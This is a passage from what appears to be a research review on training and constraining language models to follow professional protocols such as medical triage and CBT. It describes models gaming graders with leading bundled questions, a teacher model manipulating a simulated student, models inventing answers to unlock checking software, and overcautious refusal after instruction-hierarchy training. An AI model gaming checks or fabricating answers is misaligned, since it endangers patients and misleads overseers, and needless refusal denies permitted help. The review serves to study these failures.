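| Summarize and get confirmation | No end to the call without a summary and a reply | Summarizing accurately, and hearing doubt in "I suppose so" |
| Advise only on where and how soon | A fixed list of destinations and times | Keeping a diagnosis out of the rest of the conversation |

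The middle column works only if the model can't get around the software. A model that has to use a tool to give its final advice can still write "that sounds like a sprain, so rest it" while asking the caller's age. To prevent this, the clinic would have to check every message before the caller receives it, or restrict the model to approved sentences. Controlling who submits a form in CXBENCH had a similar limit.

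A required field can also lead a model to invent an answer. In *Beyond IVR*, agents sometimes copied an example value from a tool's description, such as a credit score of 700 when the customer had said 720. A triage model could similarly enter "no chest pain" without asking, and the software would then unlock the advice. The software could guard against this by requiring the caller's exact words with each answer and checking that they appear in the transcript. This check would not establish whether those words meant "no", but a nurse reviewing the call could find them quickly.

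### False alarms, delay and discretion

A checker that blocks too much can make a good agent worse. On tasks that required a change, ToolGuard lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^4 from 50% to 19%. *PolicyGuard* also reports that, with GPT 5.4, a checker given the checklist but not the full policy blocked 60% of attempted changes, compared with 44% when it had both. The full policy helped the checker recognize checklist items that did not apply.

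False alarms become a larger share of all alarms as the model skips fewer steps. In an invented example, a triage model fails to ask about danger signs in 100 of 1,000 calls, and a checker catches 90% of these omissions but wrongly flags 5% of the other calls. It raises 90 correct alarms and 45 false ones. If a better model fails to ask in only ten calls, the same checker raises nine correct alarms and about 50 false ones. A clinic that upgrades its model should test its checker again, because nurses may start to ignore alarms that are usually wrong.

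Each check by a second model also takes time. PolicyGuard needs an extra model call only before the agent changes a record, whereas PolicyGuide needs one before every reply. If each check took two seconds, a phone call with 20 replies would have 40 more seconds of silence. *Beyond IVR* left out agents that write down a plan before acting because they would be too slow for live customer service. A triage line could run the slow check only before giving advice and a faster check for danger signs throughout the call.

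Strict enforcement is most dangerous when a professional would rightly depart from the usual order. Software that requires the patient's age before continuing would delay the ambulance for a caller who opens with "crushing chest pain". The graph needs a route to emergency care from every step, and someone has to anticipate each exception. A sensible departure would not score well on JourneyBench either, because a single extra tool call reduces the score to zero.

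Therapy has far more of these exceptions. The psychologists who reviewed CBT sessions criticized models for following the textbook steps regardless of the client, and software that locked the steps in order would force models to do this. PolicyGuide, which flags a departure once and then allows it, may suit therapy better, especially if the model has to record its reason for going ahead. The ban on naming a dose needs a firmer block, with a nurse available to take over when a parent has a good reason to ask.

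## Training for protocol compliance

Reminders and checking software leave the model unchanged. A developer who can adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, can try to train it to follow a procedure more reliably. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to reproduce example replies. In *preference training*, it learns from pairs of replies to make the better one more likely than the worse one. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own replies, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

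### What ordinary training rewards

*Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that most reinforcement learning for language models treats the earlier conversation as fixed and scores a single reply. A model trained this way gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. Human feedback also introduces a bias, often pushing models toward a helpful, overly cheerful manner, according to *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). Someone comparing two replies to a caller with a twisted ankle may well prefer the one that gives advice to the one that asks about chest pain.

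Scoring whole conversations doesn't solve this if the score covers only the result. One common method of reinforcement learning, GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the rewards *R*. Each attempt gets an *advantage*,

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

and a positive advantage makes the text of that attempt more likely. Suppose a triage model handles the same call four times. The table compares a reward of one point for the right destination with a reward that adds a second point for asking about danger signs.

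| Attempt | Danger signs | Destination | Advantage, result only | Advantage, result and step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Asked | Right | +1 | +1.41 |
| B | Skipped | Right | +1 | 0 |
| C | Asked | Wrong | −1 | 0 |
| D | Skipped | Wrong | −1 | −1.41 |

When the reward depends only on the result, training reinforces the false-pass in attempt B as strongly as the proper call in attempt A. Asking and skipping have the same average advantage, so training does not teach the model to ask.

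Jian, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *C3*, call this problem "misguided reinforcement". Performance improved when they left the reward alone and reduced the credit that bad passages received, but it did not consistently improve when they added their information about bad behavior to the reward. An extra point for each step may therefore not be a reliable remedy. Reducing credit would be harder for a skipped question, which has no passage of its own, so the software would have to mark the advice that came too early.

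Badly designed step rewards can also do harm. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents and found that naive per-turn rewards lowered performance by up to 14 percentage points. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) instead grades each turn as a violation, partial adherence or full compliance, and *CM2* (2026) replaces a single pass-or-fail result with a checklist.

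### Keeping track of rules and obeying them

In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav measured separately whether a model can identify which rules are in force and whether it follows them. They first tested Llama 3.1 8B without additional training, in 240 conversations with changing format rules. It followed 88.7% of the active rules at the first turn and 65.3% at the eighth. Relapse showed no such trend, staying between 9% and 13% throughout.

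Asking the model to write out its current rules before each reply lowered the share of active rules it followed from 79.3% to 58.7% overall. Only 0.3% of the lists it wrote were correct. It left rules out, confused one type of rule with another and invented rules from the content of the task.

The researchers then taught the model this skill in two stages. In the first, it learned to list a conversation's active and withdrawn rules, and to reply when given the correct list. In the second, it wrote its own lists and replies for new conversations. The software kept a turn for further training only if the list was exactly right and the reply followed every active rule and no withdrawn one. Because software did all the checking, the method needed no human labels or stronger model.

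After training, the model wrote a perfect list on 92% of turns for the types of rule used in training. Although it had learned to record that a rule was withdrawn, it followed withdrawn rules in 25.8% of cases, up from 11.0% before training.

The filter explains part of this. It removed replies that relapsed, so the model practiced only good replies, but nothing in the training told it that a relapse was bad. Varshney and Yadav therefore added a third stage, using a form of preference training called direct preference optimization. It minimizes

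$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right),$$

where *y*⁺ is the good reply and *y*⁻ the bad one. π is the probability under the model being trained, π₀ is the probability under a copy from before this stage, σ squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets the strength. The quantity falls as the good reply becomes more likely relative to the bad one. Most of the 931 pairs set a relapse beside a correct reply to the same conversation, and the rest did the same for a broken active rule. This stage took 17 minutes.

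The next table shows results on a harder test, in which six of the 18 types of rule were new to the model.

| Training | Active rules followed | Withdrawn rules followed | Conversations without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 13.0% | 29% |
| Two supervised stages | 85% | 24.6% | 33% |
| Supervised, then all pairs | 83% | 9.4% | 37% |
| Supervised, then only pairs about active rules | 88% | 28.4% | 32% |
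| Supervised, then pairs with half the labels swapped | 85% | 24.2% | 32% |

Swapping half the labels removed the benefit, so extra practice alone was not the cause. Training on pairs about active rules made the model follow both active and withdrawn rules more often. The pairs had to show the specific failure the researchers wanted to prevent. If this holds for protocols, pairs that reward asking about danger signs may do little to stop a triage model from naming a dose. The training would also need pairs that contrast a reply that names a dose with one that doesn't.

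For familiar rules, the third stage cut relapse from 25.8% to 4.2%, while the share of perfect lists fell only from 92% to 89%. This is the best evidence that tracking and obeying are separate skills. Supervised training did not double relapse in every model. In Qwen2.5 7B, relapse barely changed after supervised training (from 23.0% to 22.0%), and the pairs then lowered it to 14.4%. Relapse doubled again in a second training run on Llama, but the final relapse rate was not clearly below that of the untrained model.

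The near-perfect tracking also depends on familiar rules. When the test included new types of rules, only about half the lists were correct. Most of a clinic's rules would be new to a model trained this way.

Training also lowered accuracy on IFEval, a test of single instructions, from 72.5% to 66.0%, and at the third turn of Multi-IF from 40.0% to 33.6%. Averaging the trained weights with the original ones recovered most or all of these losses and gave the highest share of conversations without a failure (41%), but relapse returned to 15.2%. Varshney and Yadav suggest mixing in general instruction data but did not try it. They tested two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on format rules in scripted conversations, so their results do not show how a larger model would respond to training on a clinical procedure.

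### Working out the right action and taking it

A model can also fail to act on a conclusion it has just written down. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) showed this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* with a *bandit* task, in which a player has 50 chances to press buttons that give different average rewards. A good player tries the unfamiliar buttons before settling on one. The UCB (upper confidence bound) algorithm does this by adding a bonus to each button's average reward so far, with a larger bonus for buttons it has pressed less often, and then pressing the button with the highest total.

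The researchers had Gemma 2 27B write out this algorithm, calculate the totals and then act on them. The model calculated the correct button in 87% of steps but pressed that button only 21% of the time. It pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time.

The paper describes these last two figures as shares of the steps with correct reasoning, but its chart includes them in the 87%, which would make them shares of all steps. In that case, the right action followed correct reasoning about 24% of the time instead of 21%, so the conclusion hardly changes.

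Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions, rewarding them for payouts, and both played better. The share of the ten buttons that the smaller one tried rose by 12 percentage points. It also became less likely to copy the most common action in its history. With up to ten repeats in the history, the rate of copying fell from 70% to 35%, but with many repeats the habit remained strong.

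This result suggests that training might help a triage model that repeats its own omissions, though choosing among buttons is very different from triaging patients. The researchers conclude that training narrows the gap between knowing the right action and taking it. However, they measured that gap in the largest model and trained the two smaller ones, so the smaller models' better play is only indirect evidence that the gap narrowed.

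In the same study, giving the model an extra point for each untried button during training raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. This suggests that rewarding a step can work when the step is simple and easy to verify. But the largest improvement came from making a model try every button once at the start. With that rule, Gemma 2 27B came close to UCB without any training. When software can enforce a step, enforcing it may take less work and be more effective than training a model to do it.

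### Training on conversations

#### Rewards for waiting

Before each press, a bandit player already has all the information it will get, whereas a caller reveals information gradually. Li and colleagues trained models on math and coding problems that the user revealed in pieces over several turns. The model wrote every reply itself, so its early guesses became part of the conversation it had to continue. In some conversations the software withheld a piece, and the model earned a point only by saying it could not answer.

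A little algebra shows why this second reward matters. Let *q* be the chance that information is missing, and *p* the chance that the model answers correctly when nothing is missing. Answering earns (1 − *q*)*p* on average, and abstaining earns *q*. If only correct answers earn points, abstaining earns nothing, so the model does best to guess every time. With both rewards, it does best to abstain when

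$$q > (1-q)\,p.$$

Training improved Qwen3 8B in both respects. Across four kinds of task, it kept 75.1% of its ordinary accuracy when the information came in pieces, up from 62.6% before training. It recognized incomplete problems 73.4% of the time, up from 33.5%.

The mix of complete and incomplete problems in the training conversations needs care. When a model can't tell them apart, abstaining always earns at least as much as answering if half the problems are incomplete. If a tenth are incomplete, answering earns more once *p* exceeds 0.11. The experiments with Qwen3 1.7B fit this reasoning.

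| Incomplete conversations in training | Accuracy kept when information comes in pieces | Incomplete problems recognized |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| None | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

A triage model rewarded too much for abstaining might pass every call to a nurse. It would rarely give unsafe advice, but the clinic would have no use for it. Abstaining is also easier than following a protocol, because a nurse who says "I can't tell yet" still has to work out what to ask.

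#### Learning to abandon an earlier reply

In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen and colleagues object that abstaining doesn't help when a model has already answered and the user then corrects a detail. Their method starts from conversations in which a model does worse than it would if it had received all the information in one message. It trains only the last reply. The reward combines a point for the right answer with a second term,

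$$R_s = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi_0(m_t \mid \text{full message},\, m_{<t})\Big)^{1/n},$$

where *m*₁ to *m*ₙ are the tokens of the reply and π₀ is the original model. This is the average probability (a geometric mean) that the original model would have given each token if it had seen everything in a single message. The model's own single-message work therefore serves as an anchor for its work in a long conversation.

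Training with the anchor raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on math problems that arrived in pieces from 63.8% to 85.7%. On code, which was not part of the training, accuracy rose from 31.2% to 35.0%. Ordinary reinforcement learning without the anchor raised the math score to 80.3%, and it did slightly better than the anchored version when users corrected earlier details (83.6% against 82.2%). Most of the gain on math therefore came from practicing on conversations that had gone wrong.

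Training on preference pairs lowered the same model's average score from 54.0% to 48.9% in this study, although it had been the stage that worked in *StateWise*. This may be because the good replies here came from single-message versions of the problem, whereas in *StateWise* both replies continued the same conversation and a program had identified the exact fault. The studies also differ in their tasks.

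The anchor is seriously limited for interviews because it relies on the user eventually volunteering all the information. A single message containing everything about a triage call would already include the answer to the danger-sign question, so using the model's reply to that message as the anchor would not reward the model for asking the question.

#### Staying in character

Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B across whole conversations, but to play the client (a patient, a student or a chat partner) rather than the professional. An LLM judge checked each of the model's lines against the description of its character. Consistency improved by 58.5% for the chat partner, 37.6% for the patient and 20.6% for the student. These must be relative gains, because the untrained chat partner already scored about 0.62 out of 1. Consistency stayed high in conversations of up to 60 turns.

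The result is good evidence that training can help a model stay in its role over a long conversation. It is weaker evidence that training helps a model act as a professional should, because a judge that compares each line with a character description has nothing to check when the model skips a question. The researchers also warn that their reward may penalize justified changes. A nurse chatting calmly about a sprain should sound different after the caller mentions chest pain.

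This work might indirectly benefit clinics. Simulated patients with depression often recover after a few turns of conversation, so a counselor model trained with them could score well by doing very little. Simulated patients whose symptoms lasted longer would make both training and testing more demanding.

### Deciding whose instruction prevails

Developers also train models to rank instructions by source. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Wallace and colleagues, proposed giving the system message the highest priority, then the user, then text from outside tools. The idea was based on an analogy with operating systems, which limit what an ordinary program may do. Language models at the time treated every instruction as if it came from someone with full privileges.

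In an early test of six leading models, *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that separating system and user messages did not reliably make models prioritize the system message, even when the two conflicted only about format. The models favored certain kinds of constraint regardless of which message contained them. Fine-tuning helped modestly.

OpenAI's more recent work did better. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini to follow simple rules, such as not using a banned word, while a second model kept writing messages meant to make it break them. They chose simple rules so that failures would come from prioritizing the wrong instruction rather than from the difficulty of the task. The model's average score on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score on conflicts between a business's instructions and a user's rose from 83% to 95%.

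This kind of training can teach a model to refuse anything that looks forbidden. Guo and colleagues included tasks in which refusing was the mistake, such as a request for a password described in the instructions as "not confidential". Without these tasks, the model's helpfulness score on safety tests was 0.613 instead of 0.773. Even the model trained with them did slightly worse in ordinary chat, winning 66% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, down from 71%. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) also mixes conflicting requests with compatible ones, and the model should still carry out the parts of a request that break no rule.

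The training also changed how well reminders worked. Repeating the higher-priority instruction after the user's message made the original GPT-5 Mini more robust but slightly reduced its general ability. For the trained model, the common safeguards helped less and reduced general ability more, and some made it worse. A clinic that moves to a newer model should check whether its old reminders still help.

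Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues at NVIDIA and Berkeley (*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, 2026) found that existing training sets contained conflicts over constraints but none between two complete tasks, so they made 9,544 examples of the second kind. In one, the system message tells the model to put the user's message inside a pair of tags, while the user's message tells it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The model has to treat the user's instruction as text to put inside the tags.

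The researchers scored each model by dividing its performance under a conflict by its performance without one. After preference training on these examples, the average score on four tests rose by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5 9B and 19.4 points for Gemma 4 12B. The tests covered realistic matters such as access rules and misleading text in tool results, so the skill transferred well beyond the artificial examples. In a few categories, models scored over 100% because they did better with a conflict than without one. The researchers see this as a sign of excessive caution.

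Ranking instructions could help when a parent insists on a dose the clinic has forbidden. It does little about skipped questions, because an instruction hierarchy, as *IH-Benchmark* (2026) defines it, only settles conflicts between instructions.

### Models trained for counseling and medicine

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering the Compass*, trained models on cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT). They defined eight strategies for a CBT session, including listening, guidance, cognitive reframing and wrapping up. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash write 9,688 synthetic sessions based on 23 real ones by trained peer counselors, and label each of the counselor's lines with its strategy. A model fine-tuned on these sessions first chooses the next strategy, then writes a reply to match.

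Choosing a strategy can prevent a common error. In one example, a model that did not choose a strategy asked what evidence supported a client's belief and, in the same reply, how the client might see things differently. The model that used strategies chose guidance and asked only about the reasoning behind the client's feelings. Untrained models also moved too readily to reframing and new thoughts. Fine-tuning made them much better at predicting when to listen or guide.

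It is less clear how much the explicit strategy adds. After fine-tuning on the sessions, Ministral 8B's replies resembled the reference replies fairly closely, scoring 22.9 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap. Choosing a strategy first raised this only to 23.5. For Gemini 2.0 Flash without fine-tuning, the same step raised the score from 9.1 to 13.2. Gemini had also written the reference replies, so it is unsurprising that it scored higher than the other models that weren't fine-tuned.

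Finally, Wang and colleagues had the trained Ministral 8B and an ordinary GPT-4o counsel 20 simulated clients. The clients' average rating for positive emotions rose from 2.04 to 3.10 with Ministral and to 2.97 with GPT-4o. Their average for negative emotions fell from 3.49 to 1.97 with Ministral and to 2.10 with GPT-4o. Ministral's slightly better results are impressive for a much smaller model, but GPT-4o also played the clients, and simulated patients tend to recover too easily. With 20 clients, a difference of 0.13 on each measure is weak evidence that one counselor was better. The test also doesn't show whether the trained model applies its strategies too rigidly, a fault that psychologists found in models with CBT prompts.

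The medical evidence is harder to interpret. Baichuan-M2 scored well on application in CPGBench, as one would hope of a model trained on practice instead of on facts alone. But CPGBench did not test the same model before its medical training, so the score can't show that the training was responsible.

Baichuan-M3 followed guideline pathways less closely than the general model it was built from, so a clinic that needs a model to follow the written steps would probably have to reward it directly for doing so during training. LegalOne-8B's uneven results in law are another reason not to assume that a model trained on a profession's material will follow that profession's procedures.

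### A training recipe for a triage model

These experiments suggest that better training would have the model conduct whole calls, because a score for a single reply can't reflect the problems a skipped question causes later. Some calls would start from transcripts in which the model itself had already missed a step, so that it could learn to go back. The simulated callers would give information only when asked, and some would be withdrawn or insistent. Lawyer models had some of their largest losses with withdrawn clients, and cooperative callers would give a model little practice with such people.

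The developer would score the required steps as well as the call's outcome. They could then use preference pairs to train against the remaining omissions, with each pair showing two continuations of the same call. For the final test, the developer would hold back entire protocols, such as a bank's dispute procedure, to check whether the model had learned to follow procedures or had memorized one clinic's questions.

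| Part of the recipe | What researchers have tested | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversations | Problems revealed in pieces; staying in character | A professional procedure from start to finish |
| The model's own flawed history | Wrong answers in math | Going back to a skipped question |
| Difficult clients | Messages written to make a model break simple rules | Withdrawn, anxious or rambling clients |
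| Rewards for steps and results | Customer-service agents, with mixed results | Duties that consist only of speech |
| Pairs that show the exact failure | Withdrawn format rules | Missing questions and steps in the wrong order |
| Unseen material | New rule types, new kinds of conflict, code after math | A protocol from another profession |

None of these studies combines all six parts. The studies that come closest used small models, and a leading model of December 2026 might need less training or respond to it differently.

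#### Satisfying the checker

Raising any score can be easier than achieving the purpose behind it. Abdulhai and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers trained a teacher model with a simulated student. The student preferred one way of learning but was easily persuaded to change, so the teacher earned its reward by talking the student into a way that was easier to teach.

A triage model could learn similar shortcuts. If it earns a point for mentioning each danger sign, it might combine them in one question, such as "No chest pain, trouble breathing, bleeding or confusion, I assume?" A caller who is thinking about an ankle will probably say no. A grading program would award full marks because the transcript contains the question and an answer in the right order.

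Guo and colleagues prefer rules that a short program can check, because a model can exploit the weaknesses of an LLM judge. A program can detect a banned word, but deciding whether a question gave the caller a fair chance to answer requires interpreting its meaning, so checking compliance with a protocol can't avoid judgment entirely.

Some simulated callers should therefore have a danger sign that they reveal only in response to a clear, separate question. A model that asked a leading question instead would send the caller to the wrong place and lose the point for the result. The result score would then be a check on the step score, which is already a check on lucky results. The two scores would still miss tricks that work on simulated callers but fail on real ones, so nurses should read a sample of real calls before and after each round of training.
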